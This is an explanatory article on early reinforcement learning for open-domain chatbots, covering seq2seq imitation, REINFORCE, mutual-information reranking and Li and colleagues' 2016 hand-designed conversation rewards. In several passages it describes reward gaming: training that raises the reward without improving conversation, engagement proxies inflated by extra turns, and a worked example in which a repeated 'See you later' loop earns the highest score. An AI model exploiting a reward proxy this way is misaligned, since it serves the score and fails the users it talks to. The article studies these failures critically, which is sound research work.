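# Early reinforcement learning for open-domain dialogue with hand-designed and implicit rewards

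## Conversation models trained by imitation, and the reinforcement learning needed here

Open-domain dialogue is conversation on any subject, with no task for either side to complete. Around 2015, researchers began to build chatbots for it by training neural networks to imitate large collections of human conversation. These chatbots were fluent but often dull. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups tried to improve them with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. At first, developers wrote the reward as a formula that scored a reply for qualities such as informativeness or coherence. Later, they computed it from the behaviour of the people talking to the chatbot, for instance from the sentiment of their answers. Training often raised the reward without making the chatbot better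 to talk to, and researchers spent much of their effort in those years trying to prevent this.

### Dialogue with a task

Task-oriented dialogue has a goal outside the conversation, such as booking a table. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a survey of the field, treats both task-oriented dialogue and chitchat as reinforcement learning problems. In its formulation, the reward for a booking system is based on the success rate and on keeping the conversation short, while the reward for a chatbot is user engagement, measured in turns per session, so longer conversations score higher. A program can check task success against a database, but turns per session are only a proxy for a good conversation, since a user who has to repeat everything also adds turns.

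Reinforcement learning had long been used in task-oriented dialogue systems. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert described dialogue as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action, receives a reward or cost, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. Their system trained with a simulated user on an air travel task and learned a strategy close to one that several research groups had designed by hand. At about the same time, AT&T researchers ran experiments with real callers, though the online copies of their papers are dated 2011. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2011) used 219 calls to teach a phone-based email reader when to prompt the user and how to summarise a folder.

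In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) trained NJFun, a phone line about things to do in New Jersey. They reduced the conversation to 62 states, 42 of which gave the system a choice between two actions, such as confirming the town it had heard or moving on. During 311 training calls, the system chose at random. A call earned +1 if the system ended by querying its database for exactly the activity, place and time that the researchers had assigned to the caller, and −1 otherwise. The learned policy raised task completion from 52% to 64%, a gain just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even with a reward that few would dispute, the callers' own ratings of the system did not change significantly.

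The method scaled up, but the action sets stayed small. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) reviewed systems that kept a probability distribution over what the user might want instead of a single guess. These systems typically chose among 20 or 30 summary actions, such as "confirm the type of food", and some needed around 100,000 simulated dialogues to train. A chatbot has no such list to choose from. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) brought reinforcement learning to open conversation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. They objected that earlier systems needed people to design the states, actions and rewards again for every domain.

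### Learning to reply by imitation

The sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model removed the need for a list. One part of the network, the encoder, reads the incoming message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and updates a vector of numbers, which by the end summarizes the whole message. The decoder starts from this summary and produces the reply one token at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, which becomes the input to the next step.

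Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied this to conversation at Google. They used maximum likelihood training, which adjusts the parameters θ so that the replies people actually wrote become as probable as possible. For a message x and a human reply of T tokens, the loss to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

The formula trains the model by imitation, measuring only how well it predicts the next word and not whether the reply is good.

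Vinyals and Le trained on two datasets, about 30 million tokens of chats from an IT helpdesk and 62 million sentences of film subtitles from OpenSubtitles. The subtitles did not record who was speaking, and Vinyals and Le assumed that each line answered the one before, which was often false. They measured fit by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 17 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. On the subtitles the network reached 17, against 28 for an older kind of model that predicts each word from the four before it. On the helpdesk data the figures were 8 and 18.

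The results surprised Vinyals and Le. The helpdesk model walked a user through fixing a broken remote connection. The subtitle model correctly answered that the sky was blue, that a cat could not fly and that two plus two was four, but it also said that a spider had three legs and that ten minus two was seventy-two. It said it was a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le then put 200 questions to both their model and CleverBot, a well-known older chatbot, and had four people compare the answers. At least three of the four preferred the neural model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60; the rest were ties or disagreements. The neural model clearly beat a weak opponent, but the test used single questions, so it gives little evidence of how the model would perform over ten turns.

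"A Neural Conversational Model" (Vinyals and Le, 2015) reports in its abstract that the model converses well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function", a remark that much of the later work took up. Vinyals and Le argued that people talk to exchange information, usually with some longer-term aim, while the training objective covers only the next step.

A trained model also needs a procedure for turning its probabilities into a sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. It can miss the most probable sentence, because a slightly less likely first word may lead to a very likely continuation. Beam search keeps the k best partial sentences at each step and returns the best complete sentence it finds, using roughly k times as much computation as greedy decoding.

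Researchers borrowed BLEU from machine translation to score the models' replies. It counts how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in a human reference text, and it penalises output that is too short. A reference translation determines most of what a good translation must contain, but a good reply in conversation may share no words with the reference. Li and colleagues left both BLEU and perplexity out of their evaluation because researchers disputed how well either measures the quality of a reply.

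### A conversation as a decision problem

To train for something other than the next word, one has to restate conversation in the terms that the task-oriented systems used. The *state* is what has passed so far; Li and colleagues keep only the last two turns. The *action* is the reply. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a a probability in state s, and a seq2seq model already does this. The *reward* r is a number for one reply. The *return* is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones usually multiplied by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1 for each turn of delay:

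$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

If three successive replies earn 1, 0 and 2 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return from the first is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. A reply that earns nothing itself can still have a high return because of the later replies it leads to, which maximum likelihood training cannot take into account.

One can also treat each token as an action, with the message and the tokens so far as the state. Either way, there are enormously many possible sentences. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which makes at least 10,000 to the tenth power possible sentences.

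### Learning from a score that arrives at the end

Ordinary backpropagation cannot train a model on a reward for a finished sentence, because it requires every step from the parameters to the loss to be differentiable. Maximum likelihood training meets this requirement because its loss is a sum of logarithms of the model's own probabilities. But before a finished sentence can be scored, the decoder must pick definite words. A tiny change in a probability either leaves a pick unchanged or swaps one word for another, so there is no gradient to follow. The score itself may also be a count of matching phrases, as with BLEU, or a click from a user, and neither has a derivative.

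Policy gradient methods get round this by changing the question. Instead of asking how to alter a reply so that it scores higher, they ask how to make high-scoring replies more probable. Let J be the average return when the model draws its replies from its own policy:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a)$$

The return R(a) is just a number attached to each reply, so only π depends on θ. Since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π,

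$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the policy, so sampling a single reply and computing R(a) ∇log π(a|s) gives an estimate that is correct on average. Williams (1992) introduced this family of methods under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Maximum likelihood training already computes ∇log π, so in practice the model imitates its own samples, each weighted by its return. In a conversation of several turns, each reply's weight is the return from that turn onward.

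The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the reply receives the same weight. If one phrase earned the reward, the filler around it is reinforced too. Training can distinguish the phrase from the filler only with a large number of samples.

The estimate is also noisy, and the standard remedy is a *baseline*: subtract from the return some number b that does not depend on the sampled reply, usually a guess at the average return. This leaves the average gradient as it was, because

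$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model has only two possible replies to "What did you do today?". It produces "I don't know" with probability 0.8 and "I went swimming, do you swim?" with probability 0.2. The dull reply earns a reward of 0 and the other earns 1, so the average reward is 0.2, which serves as the baseline b. The model stores a score for each reply, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. When the model samples a reply and receives reward R, REINFORCE changes that reply's score by the step size times (R − b)(1 − p) and the other reply's score by the step size times (R − b)(−p), where p is the probability of the reply whose score is changing.

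With a step size of 1, if the model samples the swimming reply, that reply's score rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the score of "I don't know" falls by the same amount. The probability of the swimming reply then rises from 0.20 to 0.47. If the model samples "I don't know" instead, the reward is below the baseline, so that reply's score falls by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the swimming reply's score rises by the same amount. The probability of the swimming reply still rises, but only from 0.20 to 0.21.

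If the same two replies earn 10 and 11 with no baseline, the difference between their rewards is unchanged, and so is the average gradient. But four times in five the model samples "I don't know", gets a 10, and makes that reply more probable. The occasional swimming reply has to reverse those updates with a much larger one. The standard deviation of the update to the swimming reply's score is 4.32, against 0.24 with a baseline of 10.2, the average return. Real systems do not know the average return, so they estimate it. Ranzato and colleagues used a small linear predictor, and Li and colleagues used a second neural network.

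REINFORCE needs more than a good baseline to be practical for text. Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to converge in reasonable time from a randomly initialised model, which almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. They instead trained by maximum likelihood first, then switched gradually to REINFORCE, starting with the last two or three words of each sentence and working backwards. On all three of their tasks, this method beat maximum likelihood training alone on the measure it was trained to improve. In translation, for example, BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7. The gain did not always carry over to other measures. Their summarisation model, trained to improve a different overlap score called ROUGE, got a BLEU of 5.8, compared with 8.2 for maximum likelihood training alone.

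Dialogue researchers also preferred policy gradients to Q-learning, the other main family of methods, because they needed to start from a pretrained model. Q-learning estimates the future reward of every action. Li and colleagues point out that these estimates can differ in scale by orders of magnitude from anything an imitation model computes, so the imitation model's parameters would make a poor starting point. Policy gradient methods can start from those parameters directly.

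### Measuring how far a model has moved

Once training starts to pull a model away from its imitation of human text, it helps to have a number for how far it has gone. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution P from a distribution Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model gives two replies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before training (Q) and 0.5 each after training (P). With natural logarithms, the divergence of P from Q is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. The order matters, because the divergence of Q from P is 0.193. Maximum likelihood training also amounts to minimising a KL divergence, with the distribution of human replies as P and the model as Q.

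If the original model had given the swimming reply a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the same move to even odds would have produced a divergence of 2.76, about twelve times as large. The divergence rises steeply when the new model favours text that the old one gave almost no probability, and much of that text is not normal language. In KL control, researchers subtract this divergence from the reward.

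## Why early chatbots answered "I don't know", and the first remedies (2015–2017)

Beam search on the first seq2seq chatbots kept producing the same few generic responses, such as "I don't know", which fit almost any message and convey almost no information. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015) reports that most of the top-ranked replies were generic, and suggests that the models may have learned only the most frequent sentences because they had too little data.

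Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, examined lower-ranked replies as well as the top one. (Li also led the 2016 paper that brought reinforcement learning to open conversation.) They trained a seq2seq model on 20 million message–reply pairs from OpenSubtitles, ran a beam search that kept 200 partial sentences at each step, and ranked the finished replies by average log-probability per token. For "what is your name?", the top reply was "I don't know." with a score of −0.91, or an average probability of about 0.40 per token. "I don't know!", "I don't know, sir." and "Oh, my god!" followed closely. "My name is Robert." scored much lower, at −1.55, or about 0.21 per token. For "How old are you?", "I don't know." scored −0.79, "I'm fine." −1.06 and "Twenty-five." −1.64.

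So the sensible answers were on the list, but ranked low. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contain "I don't know", but four stock sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the ordinary model's output on test messages from film scripts.

### The likeliest reply is rarely a typical one

Suppose people answer a certain question with "I don't know" 5% of the time, and the other 95% of their answers are spread evenly over 500 specific replies, so each occurs 0.19% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will rank "I don't know" first, because it is 26 times as likely as any other reply. Beam search looks for the most likely reply, so the chatbot answers "I don't know" every time, even though people usually give a specific answer.

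In this example, the program says "I don't know" because it always picks the most probable reply, even though no reply is much more probable than the others. The training itself worked correctly. If the program instead sampled replies in proportion to their probabilities, it would say "I don't know" only 5% of the time. Li and colleagues considered sampling but decided against it because they thought it better to find a proper objective than to add noise to an inadequate one. Developers returned to sampling a few years later.

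Dialogue models are especially prone to generic replies such as "I don't know" because one message allows so many replies. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, give the example of someone who proposes adding the film *Metropolis* to a list. Replies might praise the film, praise its director or ask whether it comes from a book. By contrast, two French translations of the same sentence share nearly all their words. The more valid replies a message has, the less probability each can receive, and common words that occur in many of them become more likely than words specific to one reply.

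Translation models also spread their probability over many outputs. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations of each source sentence from the model's distribution. On held-out sentences, these together covered on average only 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the languages. The random samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and word frequencies, while the beam search outputs strayed from them and were usually too short. This supports the view that picking the likeliest output causes the problem, and it means that having many valid replies cannot be the only difference between a chatbot and a translation system.

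### A test with shuffled translations

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tried to cause the problem deliberately. In a set of 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, they shuffled the German side of some, so that an English sentence no longer determined its German partner. They trained the same kind of seq2seq model on each version of the data and measured the length and entropy of its output. Entropy is higher when the output uses more different words and uses them more evenly. For comparison, they also trained the model on 221,000 pairs of film dialogue.

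| Training data | BLEU | Length, % of human reference | Entropy of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, no shuffling | 27.2 | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| 25% shuffled | 24.4 | 97.9 | 9.81 |
| 50% shuffled | 21.1 | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| 75% shuffled | 17.2 | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| 100% shuffled | 0.024 | 74.0 | 4.46 |
| Film dialogue | 1.84 | 81.3 | 7.92 |

With more shuffling, output became shorter and less varied, as Wei and colleagues had predicted. If the entropies are in bits, as their size suggests, the fall from 9.98 to 4.46 is equivalent to going from about 1,000 equally common words to 22.

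But nearly all of the change comes in the last step, from 75% to 100% of pairs shuffled. With 75% shuffled, the right translation still appears a quarter of the time, while the wrong ones are spread over millions of sentences, so the right translation remains the most likely output. When every pair is random, the English sentence carries no information about the German one, and this advantage disappears. The experiment therefore shows that a seq2seq model produces short, common sentences when its input is useless. Dialogue is a less extreme case, because a real message does narrow down the reply even when several answers would be good. The film dialogue model also had about 26 times less data than the translation models, which may account for some of the gap between them.

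Wei and colleagues used a linear regression to test how well the network's internal state tracked its position in the sentence. The fit for the decoder was poor in dialogue (R² of 0.17, where 1 is perfect) and good in translation (0.87). The translation fit got worse with partial shuffling, as they expected, but returned to 0.85 at 100% shuffling, which they could not explain.

In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) counted 72,000 distinct messages in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and found that 60,000 of them occur with only one reply. Most messages therefore appear not to have many replies, partly because near-identical messages are counted separately. The collection contains dozens of versions of "How are you?" that differ only in a name, and a neural network treats similar messages alike. When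 Csaky and colleagues removed messages paired with many different replies, and replies paired with many different messages, the trained models gave more diverse replies.

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, then tested how much such filtering helps by comparing the scores a model gives to "I don't know." and to the actual reply in its training data. An ordinary model scored "I don't know." higher on 71.5% of the training messages, and filtering lowered this only to 62.1%. A thorough search over training settings, such as the number of word pieces in the vocabulary and the amount of regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its data), lowered it to below 5%.

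This is hard to explain by the conversations alone, since they stayed the same and only the settings changed. The tuned model no longer preferred "I don't know" to the right answer, but human judges rated its replies only 2.7 out of 5 for interest, against 2.6 for the untuned model and 4.0 for people.

### Over-confidence in common words

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, looked for the cause of dull replies in the probabilities of single words. As a reply gets longer, the decoder depends more on the words it has already produced and less on the user's message. If the model puts too much probability on a few words early on, the error grows in later steps, which they call a snowball effect. They plotted the ten highest probabilities at every step of a reply to one message. The top probability tended to rise towards the end of the reply, and the last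 words were poor. One version of the model began to repeat itself. Another, with an attention mechanism that lets the decoder look back at individual words of the message, ended on the irrelevant word "overlapping".

Jiang and de Rijke suggested two remedies but had not tested either on chatbots. A confidence penalty adds a term to the training loss that favours more even probabilities. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the word a person actually wrote slightly below 1 and shares the rest among the other words. Their one example message cannot show that over-confidence causes dull replies, and they did not know where the over-confidence came from. Their account also doesn't explain the case above, where the model gives "I don't know" its correct 5%, so is not over-confident, but still produces it every time.

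In a follow-up, *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019) traced the over-confidence to word frequency. They found that "I" opened 72% of a model's test replies but only 14% of the replies in its training data. They argue that frequent words contribute more to the total training loss, so training favours them, and that once a reply has begun with "I", the most probable continuations are generic. But some of the gap would appear even in a perfectly calibrated model, as in the 5% example, because a word that opens 14% of replies will often be the most likely first word.

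The remedies helped a little. A common measure of variety is the number of distinct bigrams (two-word sequences) in a model's output divided by the total number of words. Jiang and colleagues raised this ratio from 8.6% to 15.6% on film subtitles with a confidence penalty, but continuing to train the ordinary model with smaller batches gave 14.2%. On Twitter data, the penalty raised it from 17.7% to 18.2%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, found that standard label smoothing lowered the ratio from 9.4% to 8.8% on DailyDialog and raised it from 9.9% to 13.1% on subtitles. Human replies scored 37.7% on DailyDialog and 43.2% on subtitles. Over-confidence seems to be part of the problem, but probably not the larger part.

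### Scoring a reply by mutual information

Li and colleagues proposed to leave the model as it was and change the rule for choosing a reply. Let S be the user's message (the source) and T a candidate reply (the target). The ordinary rule picks the T with the highest log p(T|S). They replaced this with the mutual information between message and reply, a measure of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict:

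$$\log \frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log \frac{p(T \mid S)}{p(T)} = \log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T)$$

The first step uses p(S,T) = p(S) p(T|S). The result compares how likely the reply is after this message with how likely it is in general, so a reply that people give to everything gains nothing from being common. Li and colleagues added a weight λ to control the strength of the penalty and called the method maximum mutual information (MMI):

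$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \left\{ \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T) \right\}$$

In the example, "I don't know" has a probability of 5% after the question. The phrase appears in 0.45% of training sentences, which serves as a rough estimate of its overall frequency. If we assume that each specific reply makes up 0.005% of all replies, "I don't know" is 5/0.45, or about 11 times, as likely after this question as it is in general, while a specific reply is 0.19/0.005 = 38 times as likely. With λ = 1, the specific reply therefore scores higher.

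On the ordinary score, "I don't know" leads the specific reply by log(5/0.19) = 3.27. The penalty reduces that lead by λ × log(0.45/0.005) = 4.50λ, so the specific reply scores higher only when λ is above about 0.73. With λ = 0.5, the chatbot would still answer "I don't know".

Bayes' theorem gives the rule another form. It says that log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T). Putting this into the rule, and dropping the term in p(S) because it is the same for every candidate reply, leaves

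$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \left\{ (1-\lambda) \log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T) \right\}$$

The new quantity, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. "I don't know" could answer almost anything, so it reveals little about the question, while "My name is Robert" makes the question easy to guess. If the question in the example makes up 0.1% of all messages, its probability is 1.1% given "I don't know" and 3.8% given one of the specific replies.

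The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but they need different models and have different problems. Li and colleagues call the subtraction form MMI-antiLM because it subtracts the score of a language model, the component that estimates p(T). The subtraction favours sentences with a low p(T), whether they are unusual or ungrammatical, so the program sometimes chose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence, because the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late.

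The other form, MMI-bidi (for bidirectional), needs a second seq2seq model, which Li and colleagues trained on the same data with messages and replies swapped. This model can only score complete replies, so the program first generates a long list of candidates with the ordinary model and then reranks them. For both forms, Li and colleagues added a term for the length of the reply and chose the weights that gave the highest BLEU on a set of development conversations.

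### What the new score changed

The main experiments used 23 million conversations from Twitter and the OpenSubtitles data. Distinct bigrams appear here as a fraction of all words produced.

| Method | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct bigrams | Subtitles BLEU | Subtitles distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq, beam search | 4.31 | .107 | 1.28 | .0136 |
| Seq2seq, greedy | 4.51 | .148 | – | – |
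| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | .175 | 1.74 | .066 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | .270 | 1.44 | .0303 |
| Phrase-based translation system | 3.60 | .351 | – | – |

On Twitter, the bidirectional form did best of the neural methods on both measures. On subtitles, it raised BLEU by 12.5% (the paper prints 28.2%, which does not match its own scores), while the subtraction form raised it by 36%. Li and colleagues think the bidirectional form gained less because the ordinary model's candidates for film dialogue were nearly all dull, which left the reranking step little to choose from. The subtraction form depends less on those candidates because it can change the choice of words as it generates the reply.

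The Twitter BLEU scores are somewhat biased toward MMI. The test replies were selected partly for interest and relevance, so a dull reply was less likely to match them, and Li and colleagues had tuned the method for BLEU.

For 1,000 Twitter messages, five human judges compared the bidirectional model's reply with another system's. The bidirectional model beat the ordinary seq2seq model by an average margin of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and greedy decoding by 0.08. It beat the phrase-based translation system by 0.29, although that system's replies were more varied, so variety alone does not make a reply good. The judges had instructions to prefer replies that were more specific to the conversation, the quality the method was designed to increase. In a separate test without that instruction, judges gave the bidirectional model's replies 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but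 they did not rate any other system this way, so the score has no comparison.

The sample replies are mixed. To "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary model replied "I don't know." and MMI-antiLM replied "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But to "I'm losing my grip.", the ordinary model replied "I don't know what you are talking about" and MMI-antiLM replied "I'm the only one in the world.", which is less generic but doesn't answer the message any better.

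Later attempts to repeat the gains had less success. In Jiang and colleagues' own version, MMI-bidi raised the share of distinct bigrams on subtitles from 8.6% to 12.2%, a smaller gain than they got from the extra training with smaller batches. On Twitter it lowered the share from 17.7% to 15.2%. They had 904,000 Twitter examples, far fewer than Li and colleagues, and they suspect the reverse model was at fault, because it had to guess two turns by different speakers from a single reply. Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that the bidirectional score rewards relevance rather than diversity, since the message is easier to guess from a relevant reply.

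### A rule for choosing replies, one turn at a time

Li and colleagues used mutual information only when the chatbot was producing replies. They did not train on it because adapting the criterion to seq2seq training was not straightforward, and because they wanted to try different values of λ without training a network from scratch each time. The model therefore still learned by imitation, and its own probabilities still favoured "I don't know". Every reply had to be corrected, which was slow. Jiang and de Rijke object to the beam of 200 candidates and the need for a reverse model. A smaller beam would have done nearly as well, since cutting it from 200 to 20 lowered Li and colleagues' BLEU score by only 0.14 points. But no method of this kind can choose a good reply that the beam search has not found. In 2016 Li and colleagues turned the mutual information score into a training reward.

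Test-time correction also had the advantage of working with any trained model, and the subtraction has since found other uses. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) applies it when a summarising model is very uncertain about the next word, to stop the model from filling in a common phrase that the source text does not support. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) subtracts a language model's probabilities without a given document from its probabilities with the document. Some systems also still produce several replies and then pick one. In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) have smaller language models write a set of different replies and then choose among them according to human preference. They note that most chatbots built on large language models do not explicitly model the fact that a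 message has many good replies.

The MMI formula still covers only one message and one reply, so it takes no account of what the other person could say next. In their 2016 paper, Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and counted the turns until one of them gave a generic response or largely repeated itself. Conversations averaged 2.68 turns with the ordinary model and 3.40 with MMI reranking. In one of the MMI conversations, a copy said it was going to the restroom, the other replied "See you later", and from then on both said only that. "See you later" is a likely answer to itself and makes the message before it easy to guess, so it does well on both parts of the bidirectional score at every turn.

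## The first rewards for whole conversations (2016)

In their 2016 paper, Li and colleagues blamed both generic replies and loops of repeated lines like "See you later" on training models only to predict the next line, without considering how it affects the rest of the conversation. "I don't know" may be a likely reply, but it gives the other speaker nothing to respond to. They wrote formulas to score how good a turn is, let two chatbots talk to each other, and used REINFORCE to make high-scoring turns more probable.

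Li and colleagues presented the work at a natural language processing conference in Austin in November 2016. In their survey, Gao and colleagues call it the first attempt to apply reinforcement learning to a chatbot that uses a single neural network to turn messages into replies. Two of the survey's authors also worked on the 2016 paper.

Each agent in the simulated conversations is a seq2seq model. When an agent is about to speak, the state contains only its own previous line and the other agent's answer, joined into one text for the encoder. The action is a whole utterance of any length, so the set of possible actions is infinite. The policy is the probability that the model gives to each utterance. The agent samples from it, because always choosing the most probable reply would give no gradient for training. The return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in a conversation.

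### Three formulas for a good turn

Li and colleagues call the first reward ease of answering. It draws on an idea from linguistics, that each turn limits what can come next. They listed eight dull replies that seq2seq chatbots often produce, such as "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". A turn a scores well if the ordinary model, trained by imitation, is unlikely to answer it with anything on the list:

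$$r_1 = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{s \in D} \frac{-\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(s \mid a)}{N_s}$$

Here D is the list of eight dull replies, and N_s is the number of tokens in reply s. Suppose the ordinary model would answer a turn with a six-token dull reply with probability 0.01. The logarithm is −4.61, and dividing by six and changing the sign gives 0.77. At a probability of 0.0001, the result would be 1.54. The reward is the average of eight such numbers, one for each dull reply.

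Eight phrases cannot cover every dull reply, but Li and colleagues expected them to stand in for the rest because the network represents similar replies with similar vectors. They took the probabilities of these phrases from the fixed imitation model rather than from the policy they were training. Otherwise the policy could have raised its reward by making the eight phrases improbable after any turn.

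The second reward, information flow, discourages an agent from repeating itself. The encoder turns two successive lines by the same agent, p_i and p_{i+1}, into vectors u and v, and the reward depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(u, v) = -\log \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

An agent that repeats its last line exactly gets a cosine of 1 and a reward of 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.30.

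The cosine can also be zero or negative, which leaves the logarithm undefined. Li and colleagues do not explain what their program did in that case. As the cosine falls toward zero, the reward grows without limit. A cosine of 0.001 gives a reward of 6.9, enough to outweigh a large loss of coherence. The paper's printed formula also applies the cosine a second time to the fraction. This must be a slip, since as printed it would reward an exact repetition more than a change of subject. In their survey, Gao and colleagues instead give −log sigmoid(cos), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This version is always defined and stays between 0.31 and 1.31. Neither paper makes clear which version the 2016 program used.

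With only these two rewards, a chatbot could do well by changing the subject at every turn, as Gao and colleagues point out. The third reward, semantic coherence, is there to prevent this. It is the bidirectional mutual information score from the earlier paper, with equal weight on its two halves:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}} \log p^{\text{backward}}_{\text{seq2seq}}(q_i \mid a)$$

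The first half of r₃ measures how probable the reply a is after the last two turns. The second measures how probable the other agent's last line q_i is, given the reply. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long sentences from scoring lower merely for their length. Both halves are logarithms of probabilities, so r₃ is never above zero. The first half also keeps the policy close to ordinary language, because text to which the imitation model assigns low probability loses reward. Later researchers used KL control for this purpose.

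The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose the weights.

### An example with invented numbers

When asked "How old are you?", the mutual information model answered "I'm 16." The model after reinforcement learning answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" These replies are real, but the numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. In this example, the agent is assumed to have already spoken once, so there is an earlier line to compare with.

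| | "I'm 16." | "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering, r₁ | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Cosine with the agent's previous line | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Information flow, r₂ | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Semantic coherence, r₃ | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Total | −0.67 | −0.37 |

The first total is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.11 + 0.5 × (−2.0) = 0.30 + 0.03 − 1.00 = −0.67. The second is 0.60 + 0.13 − 1.10 = −0.37. The longer reply scores higher although it is slightly less coherent. After weighting, it gains 0.10 on information flow and loses 0.10 on coherence, so its lead comes from ease of answering. It would still score higher as long as its coherence stayed above about −2.8.

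The formula can also favour the wrong reply. Suppose one agent says "See you later", the other answers "See you later", and the first says it again. People rarely answer a goodbye with "I have no idea", so r₁ might again be 2.4. The line is an exact repetition, so r₂ is 0. But it is easy to predict in both directions, so r₃ might be −1.0. The total is 0.60 + 0 − 0.50 = 0.10, well above either reply about age. With these numbers, also invented, the loop that Li and colleagues wanted to prevent scores best. An agent that repeats itself loses only the bonus for saying something new. A goodbye also does well on r₁, which measures only how unlikely a dull answer is, even though the goodbye ends the conversation.

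### Training in three stages

Li and colleagues first trained their model by imitation on about 80 million examples from OpenSubtitles. Each example used two successive lines as the message and the next line as the reply. They compared this approach to that of AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from human games before improving by playing against itself.

If the simulated conversations had started from this model, most of them would have been dull, leaving little variety for reinforcement learning to work with. So in the second stage Li and colleagues trained the model to produce replies with high mutual information directly, where their earlier method had picked them from a list. The model generated candidate replies to a message, and the fixed forward and backward models gave each one a mutual information score m, which served as the reward:

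$$\nabla J(\theta) = \nabla \log p_{RL}(a \mid p_i, q_i)\,\big[m(a, [p_i, q_i]) - b\big]$$

A separate neural network supplied the baseline b. According to the paper, it took both the message and the generated reply as input. A baseline that depends on the reply can bias the gradient, and one that predicted m perfectly would make the gradient zero. This problem would not arise if the network's input included only the words before the one being trained, but the paper does not specify whether it did.

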